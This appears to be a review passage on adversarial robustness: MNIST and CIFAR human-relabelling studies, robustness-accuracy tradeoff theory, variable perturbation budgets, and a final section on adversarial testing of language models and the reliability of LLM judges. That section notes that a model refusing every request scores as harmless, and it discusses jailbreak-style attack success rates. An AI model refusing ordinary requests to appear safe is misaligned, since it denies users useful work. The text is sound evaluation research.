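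The clearest case is a classifier whose designers proved that, for at least 87 per cent of the MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel changes its answer from the original label. On the program's 100 images at that limit, it gave the original label 96 times but agreed with the human labellers only 63 times. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with them 12 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

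The proof is correct, but it is about corrupted-instance risk, which keeps the original label. If someone turns a 3 into a 5 and the classifier still answers "3", the answer is correct under corrupted-instance risk but an error under error-region risk, because the true label is now "5". With the labellers' verdicts as the ground truth c, the guaranteed classifier was wrong on 4 of the program's 100 images under corrupted-instance risk and on 37 under error-region risk.

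### How a classifier can be too robust and still accurate

A classifier can ignore real differences between digits and lose almost no accuracy on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose the true label is the sign of one feature, which is always +1/2 or −1/2. A second feature, always +1 or −1, has the same sign in 99 per cent of the collected data, because the people who collected it left out unusual cases. A classifier that uses only the second feature is about 99 per cent accurate, and no change smaller than 1 affects its answer. But a change slightly larger than 1/2 to the first feature can change the true label without changing the classifier's answer.

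They think MNIST has features of this kind. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, though presumably not in handwriting generally. Rotating and shifting the training images made robust networks agree with people more often, but networks trained at large budgets still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

Changes of equal size can have very different effects, so a smaller budget does not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the bird in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean length of 19. Random noise of the same length left the goldfinch easy to recognise. A classifier that ignores every change of that length will give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch, while one that does not may be misled by harmless noise. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a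 distance without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a distance one could classify any input correctly by copying the label of its nearest correctly labelled neighbour.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) gives a similar pair of examples from CIFAR-10. A change of length 1.12 to a picture of a ship could make someone mistake it for a car at first glance, while a picture of a horse was still clearly a horse after a slightly longer change of 1.2.

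### The standard CIFAR-10 test

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined how often the original label is no longer correct for images perturbed within the usual budget of 8/255. Their best network still predicted the original label for 73.71 per cent of the 10,000 test images under attack, which was a record at the time. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the other 2,629 attacked images, for which the network had predicted a different label.

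An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, and the researchers describe such images as clear pictures of the wrong class. The rest showed nothing recognisable. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49 per cent.

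The researchers also estimated that people would score about 90 per cent on the full attacked test set, assuming that they would get every image right that the network did. They projected that the network's robustness would level off at about the same figure as computing power grows. But the panel was only three colleagues, and nobody relabelled the 7,371 attacked images on which the network had kept the original label. Some of those may also have changed class, in which case the network's "correct" answers on them would be errors of the kind Tramèr and colleagues found. Removing bad images only from the network's failures can only raise its score.

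*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) likewise found that changes within 8/255 "not infrequently" altered what people saw in CIFAR-100 images, for example by making a house look like a road, but gives no count. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a classifier's prediction the same, and leaves open whether robustness to small changes helps with these.

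### Does robustness conflict with accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network got 93.68 per cent of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images right, while the best conventionally trained networks get nearly all of them right. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether this loss of accuracy is avoidable.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which each label is +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label with probability 0.95. Many other features are weak, each equal to a small number η times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, no single one predicts the label well, but the sign of their average matches it more than 99 per cent of the time. An adversary who can shift every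 feature by 2η, or 0.06, can give the weak features the distribution they would have under the opposite label. The sign of their average is then correct less than 1 per cent of the time.

Every other classifier has the same problem. The first feature is wrong for 5 per cent of instances, so a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy must get at least four fifths of those right by following the weak features instead. The adversary can make the other 95 per cent of instances look just the same, with the first feature pointing to one label and the weak features to the other. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, but they now point to the wrong label. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95 per cent, or 19 per cent. For a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy, the limit is 76 per cent. Using the first feature alone gives 95 per cent accuracy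 with or without the attack.

This holds with unlimited data, but it depends on keeping the original label. Attacked instances look like ordinary instances of the opposite class, and for most of them the opposite label is now more probable. If c is the Bayes classifier, c has zero error-region risk here and there is no conflict. The original label is still defensible, since a shift of 0.06 is tiny compared with the noise and a person might not notice it. So part of the dispute is about the correct label of x'.

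In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether real images of different classes are close enough together to cause a conflict between accuracy and robustness. In four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of ImageNet's classes, they measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any pixel.

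| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training images | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is more than twice the usual perturbation budget, which is necessary for zero corrupted-instance risk.

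That separation is also sufficient, because if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the closest member. An instance moved by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same except possibly in a tie. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' problem overlap, and conclude that image classification involves no inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness.

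They blame training methods for the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network got 99.84 per cent of the training images right but 83.51 per cent of the test images, while an ordinary network got 93.81 per cent of the test images right. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed such gaps. On SVHN, it raised one robust network's test accuracy from 91.85 to 94.10 per cent, and its accuracy under attack from 54.37 to 62.41 per cent. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stresses how much training data they need.

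Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite samples, and that closer pairs may exist in the underlying distribution. The distances also don't cover images that nobody collected. On MNIST, the closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so a classifier can keep each image's original label under perturbations of up to 0.3. But people saw a different digit in a fifth of Tramèr and colleagues' images at that budget, and such a classifier would mislabel those images. Yang and colleagues' measurements support a claim about corrupted-instance risk on these datasets, which may be enough for the small budgets in the table.

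*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* instead faults the definition of robust error. It argues that requiring a constant answer around every input makes classifiers too smooth, and that a robust classifier's answer should be allowed to vary with the input.

### Results from 2026

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the classifier that minimizes corrupted-instance risk with the Bayes classifier. They allow any classifier and let the classes overlap, but they assume that each class has a continuous density and that one class becomes clearly more likely with distance from the Bayes boundary. The two decision boundaries are then at most a constant times √r apart, where r is the budget, or a constant times r if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

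Morris and colleagues attribute earlier conflict results to overly simple hypothesis classes, and describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as one about linear classifiers. That isn't quite right, because the 19 per cent limit applies to every classifier. The two results are instead compatible because the first feature in Tsipras and colleagues' problem takes only two values, so it has no continuous density, and because their budget is as large as the gap between the class averages of the weak features. Morris and colleagues also extend their theorem to finite samples, but the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features and a budget of 0.1, it is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰, ignoring constants.

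*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in some settings, adversarial training lowers a simplified transformer's ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. The amount may depend on the perturbation budget, so this result is also compatible with a small loss of accuracy at small budgets.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* points out that a more accurate classifier can even do worse than a less accurate one on perturbed inputs. Suppose there are two labels and a perturbation reverses 60 per cent of a classifier's right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. A perfect classifier then scores 40 per cent, while one with 90 per cent accuracy scores 42 per cent because some of its wrong answers become right.

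### Letting the budget vary

A single budget for the whole dataset is a poor choice if the right budget differs from one instance to another. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) show when a single budget does no harm. They define the margin rate of a budget r as the probability that a random instance lies within r of a point where the Bayes classifier gives a different label. If the margin rate is at most 1 per cent, the classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk has an ordinary error rate at most one percentage point above the Bayes error. But for some distributions, a budget only slightly too large makes this classifier and the Bayes classifier disagree on half of all instances. More data cannot help then, because a learner that gets closer to one gets further from the other.

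Even a safe budget can be too small for some instances. Suppose four points lie in a plane. Two points with opposite labels are 0.2 apart on the left, and two more are 1.1 apart on the right. The left pair limits a single budget for all the points to at most 0.1, which still lets a classifier put its boundary very close to one of the points on the right.

They propose that a classifier should keep its label constant around each instance as far as the Bayes classifier does. Because the Bayes classifier is unknown, they estimate this distance from the data. Each training example gets a budget of c times its distance to the nearest example with a different label, for a constant c of at most 1/2, so that regions with different labels never overlap. With c = 1/2, the left pair in the example gets budgets of 0.1 and the right pair 0.55. They prove that if labels are deterministic, the nearest-neighbour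 rule still approaches zero risk when trained on random points from these regions. The number of examples in their bound grows exponentially with the number of features. A longer version appeared as *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

The proposal avoids the problem of a single budget, but it relies on the dataset to show where labels change. On MNIST, half the distance to the nearest differently labelled training image is always at least 0.368, yet people judged some digits to have changed at a perturbation of 0.3. The estimated budgets are therefore too large wherever the dataset has no examples near the true boundary, and deliberately collecting ambiguous digits might be the best remedy.

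Variable budgets have since come into use for practical reasons. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the fixed budget of 8/255 with one that depends on the network's confidence about each image relative to other images. This may improve training, but a network's confidence is not evidence of where the true label changes.

### Language models

For images, researchers agree on what a test should measure, even if the perturbation budget is questionable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this agreement no longer holds for large language models. An image classifier has one task, and an attack succeeds if the label is wrong. A language model answers any request in free text, and researchers usually test whether an adversary can get it to produce something harmful. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so whether an attack succeeded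 is partly a matter of opinion.

The perturbation budget has also lost its purpose for language models. With images, the budget keeps the altered image close to the original, because replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. With a language model, developers want no input at all to produce a harmful answer, so there is no original instance to stay close to, and researchers almost always leave the adversary's inputs unrestricted. Under the earlier definitions, this is an unlimited budget, and error-region risk is 1 if the model fails on even one input. The risk is therefore the same for a model that fails often and one that almost never fails. Researchers also disagree about which inputs should count as attacks.

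A model that refuses every request never produces anything harmful, much as a constant classifier has zero prediction-change risk. A test must therefore also measure usefulness, and Rando and colleagues point out that usefulness depends on the user and the context.

Since people cannot read every output, researchers commonly use another language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues object that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, and that a defence can score well without being effective if it filters outputs much as the judge does. People without expertise also struggle to tell whether a set of technical instructions would work.

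### How well judges supply the missing labels

Judges do best when someone has already written down the correct answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a judge and a human annotator agreed 98 to 100 per cent of the time on questions with reference answers or clear criteria.

Other tasks need more judgement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the task was to decide whether a response broke a given rule. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges and five experts scored 135 attempts at finding scientific laws. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), judges decided whether a model had kept to its position or given in when challenged. The table measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

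| Work | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| *Beyond Social Pressure* | 0.41 to 0.47 | 0.40 |

In each case the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The third row is based on only 30 shared items, and most of the disagreement was over models that had partly given in. A better judge would not help much there, because people had not agreed on what counts as giving in.

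Asking a judge for a score instead of a yes or no brings other errors. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges rating a single response gave different scores on repeated runs and mostly used the top of the scale. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge scored outputs from GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and outputs from Claude models 0.16 points higher, so its errors could affect a comparison between the two.

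Agreement between automated judges and people on ordinary outputs does not extend to adversarial tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from four open models under attack, all of which one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22 per cent, as harmful. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. A vote among them would not fix this, because on some topics they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

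These figures probably overstate how bad the judges are in general. Labelling only flagged outputs excludes the many plain refusals that any judge gets right, and leaves unknown how many harmful outputs the first judge missed. Two of the four judges are built on Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are well behind current models. Restricting the test to the 41 easiest topics raised average accuracy to 70 per cent, though the researchers chose those topics by the judges' accuracy on the same data. The human labels record whether the model tried to comply, and even fewer outputs would count as harmful if the answer also had to work.

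A judge is itself a classifier, so it has its own set of misclassified inputs. Its agreement with people on a random sample measures how often it errs on outputs like those in the sample, but an adversarial test searches many outputs for one that the judge flags. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will flag at least one of 100 harmless outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore multiplies each reported success rate by the share of flagged outputs that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate.
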